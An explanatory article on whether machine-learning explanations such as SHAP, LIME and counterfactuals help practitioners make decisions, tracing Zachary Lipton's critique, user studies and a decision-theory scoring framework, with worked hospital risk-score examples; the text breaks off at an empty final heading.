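# Do explanations of machine learning models help practitioners make decisions? Lipton's critique and the evidence

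## What is a model explanation, and whose decision is it meant to help?

Machine learning models use patterns in past records to produce an output for a new case, such as a probability or a category. Many have so many interacting parts that nobody can follow how the inputs lead to the output. A model explanation is any output that gives a person an account of why a model produced a result or how the model works. Companies sell explanation tools, and researchers study them, on the premise that these accounts help practitioners (the people who use, build or check models at work) make better decisions. Zachary Lipton, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued since 2016 that the field assumed this benefit and never showed it.

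### A hospital risk score

Hospitals use models to pick out ward patients who may soon need intensive care. The Deterioration Index, made by the medical records company Epic Systems, has spread to hundreds of hospitals since 2017, according to *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults*. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* describes its use at Stanford Hospital, where the index combines 31 clinical measures into a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. A score of 65 triggers an alert to the patient's nurse and physician.

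*Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* gives the example of a predicted 78% chance that a patient's blood pressure will drop under anaesthesia. From that figure alone, the anaesthetist can't tell which factors contributed to the prediction or what to change.

A University of Michigan team built PICTURE, a rival to Epic's index that comes with an explanation for each score. *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events* (Cummings, Ansari and colleagues, 2021) reconstructs what a clinician would have seen for one real patient. The score peaked well above a possible alert threshold eleven hours before the patient moved to intensive care. This patient is the example from here on.

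### What the doctor would see

PICTURE's explanation is a feature attribution, which gives each input a number for how much it contributed to one prediction. Supplemental oxygen of 35 litres a minute contributed most (1.93), followed by an oxygen saturation that had fallen to 85% (1.09), a breathing rate of 24 (0.73), a heart rate of 124 (0.71) and a temperature of 39.1°C (0.32). The units are log-odds, a rescaled form of probability in which contributions can be added together. The list shows only the top five inputs, so the doctor cannot add them up to get the score.

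Suppose a smaller, invented model starts from a fixed score, adds 2.5 points for each breath per minute, subtracts 3 for each percentage point of oxygen saturation and adds 0.2 for each heartbeat per minute. The average patient on the ward scores 30 and the Michigan patient scores 69. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, one of the two best-known attribution methods, along with LIME. When a model is a weighted sum of unrelated inputs, SHAP calculates each input's contribution by multiplying its weight by the difference between the patient's value and the average.

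| Input | This patient | Ward average | Contribution | Contribution if the ward's average saturation were 88% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing rate | 24 | 20 | 2.5 × 4 = +10 | +10 |
| Oxygen saturation | 85% | 92% | −3 × −7 = +21 | −3 × −3 = +9 |
| Heart rate | 124 | 84 | 0.2 × 40 = +8 | +8 |
| Whole score | 69 | 30 | +39 | +27 (from an average of 42) |

The contributions add up exactly to the gap between this patient's score and the average score, so they depend on which patients are in the average. When the patient is compared with a sicker ward, breathing rate replaces oxygen saturation at the top of the list, even though the patient, the model and the score of 69 stay the same.

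Few modern models are plain sums. Suppose the score also adds 12 points when fast breathing and low saturation occur together, and we compare the patient with someone who has neither. If we introduce the breathing rate first, the score gains the 12 points only when we add the saturation, so we credit them all to saturation. If we reverse the order, we credit them all to breathing rate. SHAP averages over every possible order, so it credits 6 points to each input.

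Lundberg and Lee proved that only one set of contributions meets three conditions: the contributions add up to the output, a missing input gets zero, and an input never loses credit when the model changes to rely on it more. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the proof assumes a method for computing the model's output when part of the input is unknown, and that the choice of method affects the contributions. Lipton and Chai call this choice arbitrary in their lecture slides, *"Interpretable" Machine Learning*.

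*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a method that explains a model's prediction for a single case. LIME breaks the case into parts that are either present or absent, such as symptoms, makes many variants with some parts missing, and runs the model on each. It then fits a weighted sum of a few parts to the results, counting the variants closest to the original most heavily. In the paper's example, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and the doctor sees that "sneeze" and "headache" count towards the prediction and "no fatigue" counts against it. The sum describes the model only for cases similar to this patient's. If the model behaves irregularly even among those cases, the explanation is not faithful, meaning that it does not correctly describe what the model computes.

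For images, the equivalent is a saliency map, a heat map laid over the picture. *Augmenting existing deterioration indices with chest radiographs to predict clinical deterioration* combines scores like these with chest X-rays, and a saliency map for such a model might show a doctor part of the patient's left lung in red. LIME can produce a map like this by greying out patches of the image and recording how the output changes. Other methods calculate how the output would respond to a tiny change in each pixel. Both kinds of map mark a place on the X-ray, but the doctor still has to work out what in that place mattered.

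A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the model's output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed it mainly for people subject to automated decisions, such as a loan applicant who was refused on an income of £30,000 but would have got the loan on £45,000. For the invented score, the doctor might read that a saturation of 87% would have meant a score of 63 and no alert. A breathing rate of 22 would also have prevented the alert, with a score of 64.

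A counterfactual usually aims for the smallest change to the inputs, which requires a way to compare changes in different units, such as breaths and percentage points. When Wachter and colleagues used a plain measure of distance on law school records, the counterfactual for a student with a grade average of 3.7 required an average of −1.6, and the one for a student with 2.7 required 8.4. Rescaling each input by its normal spread gave plausible averages. The method also doesn't account for cause and effect. A doctor who turns up the oxygen to raise the saturation reading to 87% has lowered the score, but may have done nothing about the pneumonia.

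Some systems instead show similar past cases, such as the few patients in the training data whose records are closest to the current patient's. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (2023) reports that people in user studies generally found such cases more convincing than other explanations.

All of these are post-hoc explanations, produced after training for a model that a person cannot read directly. A transparent model, such as a short rule list or a points score, needs no separate explanation. "The best explanation of a simple model is the model itself," Lundberg and Lee write. Hospitals already have a transparent model in the National Early Warning Score, from Britain's Royal College of Physicians. Staff look up points for each vital sign in a published table and add them. Epic, by contrast, has not published the details of its index.

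A readable model may or may not be less accurate than an opaque one. Across 33,472 hospital stays, Cummings and colleagues found that PICTURE ranked a patient who later deteriorated above one who did not about 85% of the time, against 78% for the points score. On a smaller set of stays where Epic's closed index could also be compared, the index and the points score each ranked such pairs correctly about 80% of the time. *GFGE* (2026) notes that a readable model does not always give its readers the information they need. A nurse can check how the points add up and still not know why a patient is getting worse.

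For large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, researchers also use sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder splits a network's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. People then try to name each feature based on the texts that activate it.

### Who decides what

The ward doctor has to decide whether to follow one prediction, and so whether to go to the bedside now, call the intensive care team, or carry on with the round. A fraud analyst with a flagged payment and a store manager with a suggested order face a similar choice. Each needs a reason to think that the particular output is right or wrong.

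The engineer who maintains the score decides whether and how to change the model, and a recurring fault matters more to that decision than a single odd alert. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number happened to correlate strongly with the diagnosis. Ordinary accuracy tests would not have exposed this flaw, because the test data shared it. An attribution that ranked "patient ID" near the top would have exposed it, and the engineer could then have removed the ID from the model's inputs.

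An auditor or executive decides whether to approve or deploy the model. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model to behave reasonably once it is in use. Explanations of a few well-chosen cases might help someone decide whether to trust the model, though a hospital board would presumably also want to know how often the alerts are wrong.

In practice, engineers got most of the explanations, at least at first. Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, interviewed about fifty people at some thirty organisations. Machine learning engineers were the most common audience and used explanations mostly to debug their own models, though loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators at some organisations also used feature attributions. Data scientists in finance, where regulation requires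 an internal audit of every deployed model, hoped explanations would help them show that a model was sound. Some executives promoted explainability as a matter of company principle, and it sometimes became a formality. Bhatt and colleagues also found that organisations had no settled way of deciding why they wanted an explanation. The interviews are now seven years old, and they record what people said about their tools but did not measure whether the tools worked.

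Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, suggest that explanations tend to suit engineers partly because many methods have no stated user, and so make most sense to the people who build models. They also warn against inferring a person's needs from their job title. A physician who reports that the score keeps misjudging patients with chronic lung disease is taking part in the decision to change the model, and an auditor may want the case-by-case detail that designers usually reserve for developers. Some uses involve no decision by the reader, as when managers use explanations to justify a system's outputs to customers and clients (*Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, 2025).

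### From explanation to result

An explanation can improve one of these decisions only if the practitioner reads it, it changes something they believe, the new belief leads them to act differently, and that action gives a better result than the old one would have. An explanation's actionability is the extent to which it changes someone's decision and improves the result.

Suppose the doctor sees oxygen saturation at the top of the list, looks at the patient's finger and finds that the sensor has slipped. The explanation has then helped the doctor discount the alert and spare the patient a needless transfer. But the doctor may never open the list, or may learn nothing from it. Cummings and colleagues concede that the inputs on their patient's list may seem obvious, and anyone at the bedside would know about 35 litres of oxygen a minute. They reply that Epic's index missed this patient altogether.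 This supports PICTURE's score, but the doctor would have had that score without the list. An explanation can also lead to a worse action, when a plausible list of reasons persuades the doctor to follow a wrong score. Researchers call following a model's wrong advice overreliance.

Whether practitioners like an explanation, or feel they understand it, concerns only the early steps from explanation to decision. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) put 19 intensive care physicians in a simulation suite with eye-tracking glasses. The physicians set drug and fluid doses for a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, then saw a fictional AI recommendation beside four explanations and could revise the doses. Unsafe recommendations drew more looks at the screen than safe ones (962 fixations on average, against 704), but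 nearly all the extra attention went to the recommendation. The explanations got no clearly greater share, though with so few physicians the study could have missed a real difference.

Afterwards the physicians rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but their ratings were unrelated to where they had looked. They gave similar past cases the lowest rating, 1.4, yet looked at them the most relative to the space they took up on the screen. Physicians' final decisions are no substitute for gaze data either. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* argues that a doctor who adopts the advice may never have gone back to the X-ray to check it.

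Studies that measure patient outcomes don't always show whether the explanation made a difference. In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) studied a sepsis alert in two San Diego emergency departments. The alert showed nurses the model's warning and, as an explanation, the inputs that had contributed most to it. In more than half of cases the nurse chose the reply "Will notify MD immediately", and those patients received antibiotics sooner. Among sepsis patients, 9.5% died in hospital, compared with the 11.4% that the researchers' statistical model projected without the alert. The study compared the months before the launch with the months after, so other changes over that time may have contributed to the difference. Nurses always received the warning and explanation together, so measuring what the explanation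 added would have required a second group who received only the warning.

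## What exactly did Lipton argue?

Lipton argued that researchers had not said what their explanations were supposed to achieve, so nobody knew what to compare. This problem is more basic than the San Diego sepsis study's lack of a comparison group, which a better study could fix.

Lipton first questioned claims about interpretability in 2015, as a doctoral student at the University of California, San Diego, in *The Myth of Model Interpretability*, a post on the data science website KDnuggets. He challenged the common belief that simple statistical models are interpretable, meaning roughly that a person can understand them, while neural networks are black boxes. His example was a model that predicts diabetes from a weighted sum of facts about a patient. If the model has only a few inputs, someone could explain a prediction by naming the largest contributions, such as sugar intake and body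 mass. But if it has a million inputs and the evidence is spread across all of them, that explanation would leave out most of what the model used. The weights can also mislead. If the model includes the patient's blood glucose, it may give sugar intake hardly any weight, and a reader could wrongly conclude that sugar doesn't matter. Lipton still thought the desire for interpretability was often sincere and justified, and he ended by asking why people want it and what they would give up to get it.

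### What accuracy leaves out

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, reviewed the reasons machine learning papers gave for wanting interpretable models. The reasons varied and sometimes conflicted, and many papers called a model interpretable without defining the word.

Lipton tried to work out what people want from interpretability by looking at how researchers normally judge a model. They run it on past cases it has not seen and compare its predictions with what happened. The resulting accuracy figure depends only on the predictions and the outcomes, so a post-hoc explanation, which changes neither, can't improve it. If a hospital has seen the figure and still asks for an explanation, it presumably wants something the figure doesn't measure. Lipton concluded that people demand interpretability when accuracy on test cases doesn't reflect the real consequences of using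 a model. An employer, for example, wants a hiring model to be lawful and ethical as well as good at picking productive staff, but has no formula for ethics that a computer could optimise.

This inference is slightly weak, because people also ask for explanations out of curiosity or habit. Lipton allows for this and warns that a demand for transparency can be "a concession to institutional biases against new methods".

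Lipton grouped the aims he found in the literature into five: trust, causality, transferability, informativeness and fairness. He found that trust had several meanings. If it means confidence that the model is usually right, a good accuracy record is enough and an explanation adds nothing. If it means willingness to hand over control, the user needs to know which cases the model gets wrong. Handing over control loses nothing if the model errs only where people also err, but the model still needs supervision if it errs on cases people find easy. Trust may also just be a feeling of ease, which need not serve any purpose.

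Some people want a model's patterns to suggest causal hypotheses that scientists can test, such as a link between thalidomide and birth defects. But the model learns only associations, and some unrecorded factor may cause them. Transferability means that a model still works when conditions change, sometimes because people are using the model. One model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low risk because hospitals had treated such patients more aggressively. Borrowers can raise their credit scores by asking for higher credit limits, without becoming better able to repay.

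Informativeness is the aim closest to the ward doctor's needs. Lipton compared the decision-maker to a doctoral student who asks an advisor where to submit a paper. If the advisor just names a conference, the student can't combine the advisor's knowledge with their own, even if the advice is good. On fairness, Lipton argued that accuracy figures give little assurance that predictions of reoffending don't discriminate by race. He added that people who want to contest a decision need an explanation with claims they can check, and that little published work dealt with this.

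A single method is unlikely to serve all five aims. For example, PICTURE's list of top inputs might inform the doctor on the ward, but it would not show that any of those inputs caused the deterioration or that the score would work in another hospital.

Lipton found just as much variety in the proposed remedies, which he divided into transparency and post-hoc explanation. Some people call a model transparent if a person could work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time. Others require each input and weight to make sense by itself, or a proof that training settles on a single answer. A linear model (a weighted sum of its inputs) with thousands of inputs meets the last standard, but nobody could work through it by hand, and Lipton thought it could be less transparent than a compact neural network. Even a single weight can be hard to interpret. For example, flu vaccination may appear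 to raise or lower the risk of flu, depending on whether the inputs also identify elderly people. Lipton therefore rejected the general claim that linear models are more interpretable than neural networks.

Lipton was fairly open to post-hoc explanations. They can be useful without revealing how a model works, as when a diagnostic tool shows a doctor similar past cases, and developers don't have to give up accuracy to provide them. But if developers tune an explanation method to satisfy its audience, it may produce plausible explanations that mislead. Lipton noted that people give such explanations too. Colleges and employers credit successful applicants with "leadership" or "originality", words that often disguise racial or gender discrimination.

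Lipton therefore argues that anyone who calls a model transparent should say in which sense, and can then show directly that the model is transparent in that sense. A post-hoc explanation should come with a clear objective and evidence that the explanation achieves it.

In the blunter journal version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2018), Lipton added that few authors say precisely how their solution is useful. He also wrote that the literature had "dodged the issue of correctness", sometimes by asking people which explanations they preferred. One of his examples was LIME, whose explanation of an image may depend heavily on how someone has divided the picture into patches. Without a stated objective, nobody can say which division is right.

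### Nobody had asked the doctor

Between the two versions, Lipton wrote a short conference essay, *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* (Lipton, 2017), about the people whom explanations are supposed to help. It begins with an invented plea, of a kind he often heard, that a neural network can give the right answer but a doctor will not accept it without knowing why. Lipton wrote that few of the researchers who repeated such pleas had asked doctors what they would not accept, or what they wanted instead. They went straight to proposing methods, and the field ended up with "a surfeit of hammers, and no agreed-upon nails". Sometimes an appealing picture was the only proof that a model was interpretable.

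Asking critics what they want might also reveal that no explanation would satisfy them. If they want a decision-maker that understands what a loan is, explaining a model trained on past loans will not help, because the model has no such understanding. This applies to linear models as well as neural networks, since neither has any concept of a loan or of fairness.

In the same essay, Lipton criticized people who dismiss all efforts to explain models because humans can't explain their decisions either, yet we trust humans. Lipton replied that every speaker at the conference could explain why they had submitted a paper and how they had expected it to lead to a trip to California. People may lie or leave things out, but their explanations draw on knowledge of how the world works. He wrote that dismissing these explanations wholesale "tramples on common sense". He also doubted that anyone who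 makes this argument has stopped asking other people for reasons.

A year earlier, Lipton had suggested that people may reach decisions in one way and explain them in another. The two positions are compatible if an explanation can be useful without describing how the decision was made, which he had also said of post-hoc explanations.

By 2022 Lipton's criticism was harsher. In *What's wrong with "explainable A.I."*, a Fortune article, Jeremy Kahn quotes Lipton's view that "most of today's explainable A.I. is nonsense". Lipton told Kahn that many radiologists had asked him for help after their hospitals installed software for reading medical images. The software's explanations made no sense or didn't address what the radiologists wanted to know. Lipton said companies kept advertising explanations because they thought doctors would not trust the product without them, but that maybe doctors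 shouldn't trust it.

Radiologists who were happy with their software had no reason to contact Lipton, so his experience can't show how common the problem was. Kahn had firmer evidence on a related point. According to a 2020 study in The BMJ, most deep learning algorithms for medical imaging had not gone through the kind of rigorous randomised trial that a new drug needs for approval. Kahn wrote that, at worst, companies were using explanations to gloss over this. Lipton now works for a vendor himself. The health technology conference ViVE lists him on its speaker page, *Zack Lipton*, as chief technology officer and chief scientist of Abridge, which sells hospitals software to relieve doctors of clerical work.

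### Which other inputs?

The most technical part of the argument is in the slides for Lipton and Chai's December 2023 lecture at Carnegie Mellon. Lipton and Chai treat a model as a function *f*, which assigns an output *f(x)* to every input *x*. At a single input, the only thing to report about the model is its output, so any further information must concern what the model does with other inputs. They ask which other inputs an explanation should cover, and how it should summarise them.

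The invented ward score illustrates this point. The claim that low oxygen saturation added 21 of the Michigan patient's 69 points is about an imaginary patient with the same breathing and heart rates but the ward's average saturation, who would score 48. The figure of 9 points, from the comparison with a sicker ward, is also true of the model, but it is about another imaginary patient, who would score 60.

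In a weighted sum, each percentage point of saturation is always worth 3 points, so anyone who knows the weight can answer every question of this kind. In a neural network, an input has no fixed effect on the output. Lipton warned in 2016 that changing a single pixel can produce a very different saliency map.

Lipton and Chai describe how this problem arises in popular methods. LIME's output depends heavily on which variants of the case it tries, how much weight it gives to the closest ones and how far it simplifies the result. SHAP needs something to substitute for a missing input. Integrated gradients, another attribution method, adds up the model's responses along a path from a baseline to the actual input. The baseline should contain no signal, but a black image and an image of random noise could both qualify, and they produce different attributions. Lipton and Chai conclude that the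 inventors of such methods list some sensible properties the methods should have but never explain coherently what problem the methods solve.

The slides also class one kind of evidence for the methods as confirmation bias. Lundberg and Lee had reported that SHAP agreed with people's own explanations much better than other methods did, but an explanation can match what people expect and still be wrong about the model.

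A defender of these methods could fairly reply that the choice of other inputs stops being arbitrary once someone asks a specific question. If the doctor wants to know why the patient scores higher than yesterday, yesterday's readings are the obvious baseline. But a defender who says this accepts Lipton's point from 2016, because the method can't supply the question.

### Three separate claims

Lipton makes three claims across these texts: that explanations had no stated purpose, that nobody had shown they had a benefit, and that vendors were using them to win trust they had not earned. These claims need different kinds of support.

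Anyone can check Lipton's complaint about purpose by reading researchers' papers, because it concerns what they wrote. A researcher can answer it by saying who the explanation is for and what it should help that person do. Bhatt and colleagues later conducted interviews and found the same gap in organisations that were already using explanations.

Lipton's complaint about missing evidence puts the burden of proof on the people who propose explanations. The 2016 paper reports no experiment on decisions, so it can't be cited as proof that explanations don't work. Lipton also says in it that post-hoc explanations may give practitioners useful information.

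Lipton's charge against vendors concerns their conduct and doesn't depend on whether explanations are useful, since a vendor could oversell a poor model with an explanation that some doctors find helpful. Supporting the charge would require evidence of how well the products perform and whether the explanations lead buyers to overestimate that performance. Lipton offered mainly anecdotes.

In his texts from 2015 to 2018, Lipton wrote about objectives, usefulness and trust, but never used the word "actionable". That term entered the discussion later, and it suits some of the five aims better than others. An explanation meant to inform a doctor should change some of the doctor's decisions, but one that gives a scientist a hypothesis may not lead to a decision for years.

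### Two early responses

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) agree with much of Lipton's critique and try to make the field more rigorous. They trace the need for explanations to "incompleteness" in how people have specified a problem, which is close to Lipton's mismatch. A problem is incomplete when people can't fully state the goal or list the ways a system might fail. For instance, a clinical system might aim to control cholesterol but ignore whether patients will stick to the treatment. Uncertainty alone doesn't make a problem incomplete. Engineers can quantify the uncertainty in an estimate of a missile's position and reason with it. Doshi-Velez and Kim see no need for explanations where mistakes do little harm or long use has shown that a system works well enough, and they give postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance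 as examples.

Doshi-Velez and Kim also complain that researchers judged interpretability by a standard of "you'll know it when you see it", and they propose three levels of evaluation instead. In application-grounded evaluation, practitioners do their real task, such as diagnosing patients, and researchers measure whether explanations help them do it better. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest comparing the result with how much explanations from other people help. In human-grounded evaluation, lay people do a simplified task, such as predicting a model's output from the input and an explanation. In functionally-grounded evaluation, researchers score explanations without human subjects, using a stand-in for quality such as how few inputs a model uses. Ideally, earlier experiments with people have shown that the stand-in is a good one.

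Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that the evaluation should match the claim. A researcher who has only counted a model's inputs may claim to have made a simpler model, but can't claim that doctors will diagnose better with it. This rule makes Lipton's demand easier to apply, though their scheme is more lenient than he was. For example, they suggest a human-grounded experiment in which people see pairs of explanations and choose the better one. A year later, Lipton criticised the field for relying on what people prefer.

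Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, questioned whether interpretability was the right goal. People usually want it for the sake of something else, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination, and Krishnan argued that they should discuss those ends directly. Interpretability is only one possible solution, and treating its absence as the problem leads people to overlook others. For example, a hospital that fears its risk score works badly for one ethnic group could compare error rates between groups without explaining any individual score.

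Krishnan also distinguished the cause of an output from its justification. Pedeferri's (2021) summary of *Against Interpretability* quotes a comparison with someone who, when asked for the reason behind an answer, describes how their neurons are firing. Similarly, a feature attribution could correctly describe what affected a patient's score and still give the doctor no reason to believe the score.

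Krishnan did not claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning the concept. But Lipton asked proponents of explanations only to show that an explanation achieves its aim. If Krishnan is right, they should also consider whether something else, such as more thorough testing of the model, would achieve it better.

### A test from Lipton's own group

Lipton's group at Carnegie Mellon later tested the common claim that explanations help people understand a model, in *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021), which Lipton co-authored. They paid 173 online workers to interact with models that classify hotel reviews as genuine or fake. People classify only about 60% of these reviews correctly, so the participants had few preconceptions that might interfere. One model was linear, a weighted sum of the words in the review, and was right 87.8% of the time. The other was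 BERT, a neural network for language, which was right 89.8% of the time.

For each review, participants first guessed the model's prediction. They then had three minutes to edit the text to make the model less confident or change its prediction. They could not change the experience the review described, so they could shorten "My husband and I" to "We" but could not invent a complaint about the staff. The model's confidence updated as they edited. Each participant practiced on 20 reviews and was tested on 10, with one test after every two practice reviews. Explanations, in the form of highlighted words, appeared only during practice, so any advantage in the tests had to come from what participants had learned.

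Participants with the linear model saw either no explanation or the model's word weights. For BERT, some saw explanations from LIME or integrated gradients. Others saw word weights from a linear "student" model that Arora and colleagues had trained to imitate BERT. The student gave the same verdict as BERT on 88.2% of the extra reviews they had collected for this purpose. A final group saw the student's weights and a list of 40 words, the 20 that the student most strongly associated with each verdict.

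| Model | Explanation during practice | Verdicts guessed correctly (practice and test) | Verdicts changed by editing (test) | Average drop in confidence, in points (test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | None | 53.1% | 15.0% | 5.9 |
| Linear | Its own word weights | 54.5% | 16.0% | 8.9 |
| BERT | None | 57.1% | 12.4% | 9.2 |
| BERT | LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 |
| BERT | Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 |
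| BERT | Student's word weights | 60.5% | 21.3% | 14.9 |
| BERT | Student's word weights and cue words | 55.7% | 31.6% | 23.6 |

No explanation clearly improved the guesses, which were only slightly better than chance. This was true even of the linear model, whose weights describe it perfectly. Participants who could see those weights during practice changed the model's verdict on 36.7% of reviews, against 8.2% without them. In the tests, where the weights were hidden, this advantage almost disappeared. The model's confidence still fell about 3 points more than without an explanation. Arora and colleagues call this difference significant at the 5% level in their text, but their table marks it only at the 10% level, with a margin of error that includes zero.

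With BERT, integrated gradients helped during practice but not in the tests, and LIME helped in neither. Inattention doesn't seem to explain this, since more than half of the LIME group's first deletions and substitutions were in the most strongly highlighted fifth of the words. Only the list of cue words clearly helped. People who saw it changed the verdict on 31.6% of test reviews, compared with 12.4% for people who had seen no explanation. The student's weights without the list also seemed to help, but less, and that result could be due to chance.

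This pattern fits the lecture's question about other inputs. LIME describes how BERT behaves near one review, so the participant has to guess how much of that applies to the next one. The cue words apply to every review, but they come from a model that imitates BERT and sometimes gets its behavior wrong.

Arora and colleagues write that a simple student model can provide "actionable insights" about BERT. The action in their experiment was manipulating a classifier, a skill an engineer might well need to make a fraud filter harder to fool. But participants never had to decide whether a review was fake, so the experiment can't show whether explanations would have helped them do so. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's scheme, it is a human-grounded evaluation, with lay people and a simplified task. With only about 25 people in each group, it could also have missed a modest benefit from LIME or integrated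 gradients. The result gives Lipton some support, since these two widely used methods produced no measurable lasting benefit. It also counts against his harsher remarks about explainable AI, because a different explanation of the same model worked.

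## How could one tell that an explanation improved a decision?

To show that an explanation improved a decision, researchers need to know what people would have decided without it and how to tell a better decision from a worse one.

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) calls research on AI models actionable if its insights guide actions towards a goal outside the research field, such as safer treatment. It defines actions as human decisions "that would not have been taken otherwise". Suppose the ward doctor reads PICTURE's list of top inputs and calls the intensive care team. If she would have called them anyway, her call is not an action in this sense. Nobody can observe what the same doctor would have done for the same patient without the list, so researchers have to compare groups of similar decisions made with and without it.

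Orgad and colleagues grade actionability on two scales. Concreteness is how precisely the researchers describe the action, from "could inform safety research" up to an exact specification. Validation is how much evidence there is that the action helps. A proposal that nurses should check the finger sensor whenever oxygen saturation tops the list would be concrete but have no validation until someone tested whether it spared patients needless transfers. Most existing work is low on both scales, according to the companion website for Orgad and colleagues' paper, but such work can still prove useful later. In 2021, researchers suggested that some layers of a language model work like a lookup table, and they recommended no particular action. Others then used the idea to build tested methods for editing what a model has learned.

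The definition requires only that the action be new. Orgad and colleagues say that actions should "ideally" lead to improvements. They recommend evaluating explanations shown to users by measuring whether people do their task better. Researchers must still decide what the task is and what counts as doing it better.

Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, thinks this gap is serious. In *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, she gives the example of an auditor who has to detect whether a model's training data included toxic comments. That description fits many different tasks, depending on what the auditor sees, how common toxic training data is and how the researchers score right and wrong answers. If explanations don't help the auditor, the explanation method may be poor, but the task may also have been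 too easy or too hard, or the auditor may have been aiming for a different score from the one the researchers used. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, which analyses recent papers from three leading machine learning conferences, also criticises vague evaluation goals.

### Scoring a decision

Hullman's remedy comes from statistical decision theory. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Hullman, Guo and Ustun, 2025; revised by Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2026) describes how to apply it to explanations. Researchers first turn the task into a decision problem by specifying the possible states of the world, the available actions, a score for each combination of action and state, and how the evidence relates to the states.

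In the paper's medical example, the state is whether a patient has a disease, and the action is whether to do a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the disease is present and 0 if it is not. Not doing one scores 0.5 either way. The doctor's evidence is the patient's data, a model's prediction and an explanation.

Suppose that 30% of patients are ill, and that a biopsy scores 1 if the patient is ill and 0 if not, while no biopsy scores 0.5. A doctor who ignores all evidence has to treat everyone alike, so she averages 0.3 if she biopsies everyone and 0.5 if she biopsies nobody. Now suppose the evidence identifies a high-risk group, also 30% of patients, in which each patient has a 90% chance of being ill. An ideal reasoner biopsies only this group and averages 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.62.

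| Decision-maker | Who gets a biopsy | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal reasoner without evidence | Nobody | 0.50 |
| Doctor without an explanation | Two thirds of the high-risk group | 0.58 |
| Ideal reasoner with evidence | The whole high-risk group | 0.62 |
| Doctor with a persuasive but misleading explanation | The whole high-risk group and one in seven of the others | 0.57 |

Hullman, Guo and Ustun use these scores to define three values. The theoretic value is the gap between the ideal reasoner's scores with and without the evidence about individual patients, here 0.12. It limits how much an explanation could help a sensible doctor gain from that evidence. If it is close to zero, researchers can't use the task to test whether explanations work, and should choose another before recruiting participants.

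The human-complementary value is how much the evidence could add to what people already know. To estimate it, researchers collect the decisions people make without the explanation and calculate the best score an ideal reasoner could get knowing only those decisions. They then subtract this from the ideal score with the full evidence. In the example, the ideal reasoner can do no better than copy the doctor and score 0.58, so the human-complementary value is 0.04.

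The ideal reasoner sometimes reverses a person's decisions instead of copying them. A confused doctor who biopsies everyone except the high-risk group would score 0.18, but her decisions identify the group perfectly, so anyone who reversed them would score 0.62. The evidence has no human-complementary value for her, because she already has all the information and is only using it badly.

The behavioural value is the difference the explanation actually makes. To measure it, researchers randomly assign some people to receive the explanation and others to receive everything except it, then compare their average scores. An explanation that leads the first doctor to biopsy the whole high-risk group raises her score by 0.04, a third of the possible 0.12. In the last row of the table, the explanation persuades her to biopsy the whole group but also some low-risk patients, and she does slightly worse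 than without it.

The behavioural value can exceed the theoretic value. For example, an explanation that corrected the confused doctor would have a behavioural value of 0.44. Hullman, Guo and Ustun see such a result as a sign of a badly designed task, because telling people how common the disease is could also have improved their decisions.

All these figures depend on the scoring. In the 2025 version of the paper, a correct biopsy scores 0, an unnecessary one −100 and no biopsy −10. On that scale, a biopsy for a high-risk patient scores −10 on average, the same as no biopsy, so the evidence that was worth 0.12 is now worth 0. Neither version gives a missed disease a lower score than a biopsy rightly avoided, which few doctors would accept. When the right scoring is unclear, the revised paper suggests calculating the value of the evidence under a family of scoring rules and reporting the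 lowest value.

A score can also leave out something the decision-maker cares about. A reader of Hullman's blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* imagined an AI counsellor that advises a student not to major in physics because she would probably regret it. If the explanation is that the department mistreats women, some students might enrol out of indignation. If decisions are scored by regret, the explanation made theirs worse, though the students might disagree. Hullman replied that a fuller theory should cover cases where researchers have specified the decision problem wrongly.

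### The estimate from hospital data

Hullman, Guo and Ustun applied their biopsy scoring to chest X-rays from a large public set of hospital records. They estimated that ideal use of the images would add about 0.12 to the score, roughly a quarter of the baseline, which is almost the same as in the invented example. On this estimate, the task passes the first check because there is room for an explanation to improve decisions.

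But the researchers simulated the human decisions in this demonstration, which concerned heart dysfunction rather than biopsies. They inferred the disease from two blood tests and generated the decisions by applying a rule to findings in the radiologists' reports, such as an enlarged heart. They estimated that the human-complementary value was also about 0.12, so the simulated decisions apparently gave the ideal reasoner little information beyond how common the disease was. Real cardiologists might well have known more, which would have left less for an explanation to add.

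The ceiling is also approximate. Every X-ray is unique, so a reasoner who had seen the answers could memorise the result for each image and appear perfect. To prevent this, Hullman, Guo and Ustun grouped similar images and required the decision rule to work about as well on new cases. Grouping discards detail, and they acknowledge that a person looking at the original images could in principle beat the ceiling.

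### Why an ideal reasoner needs no explanation

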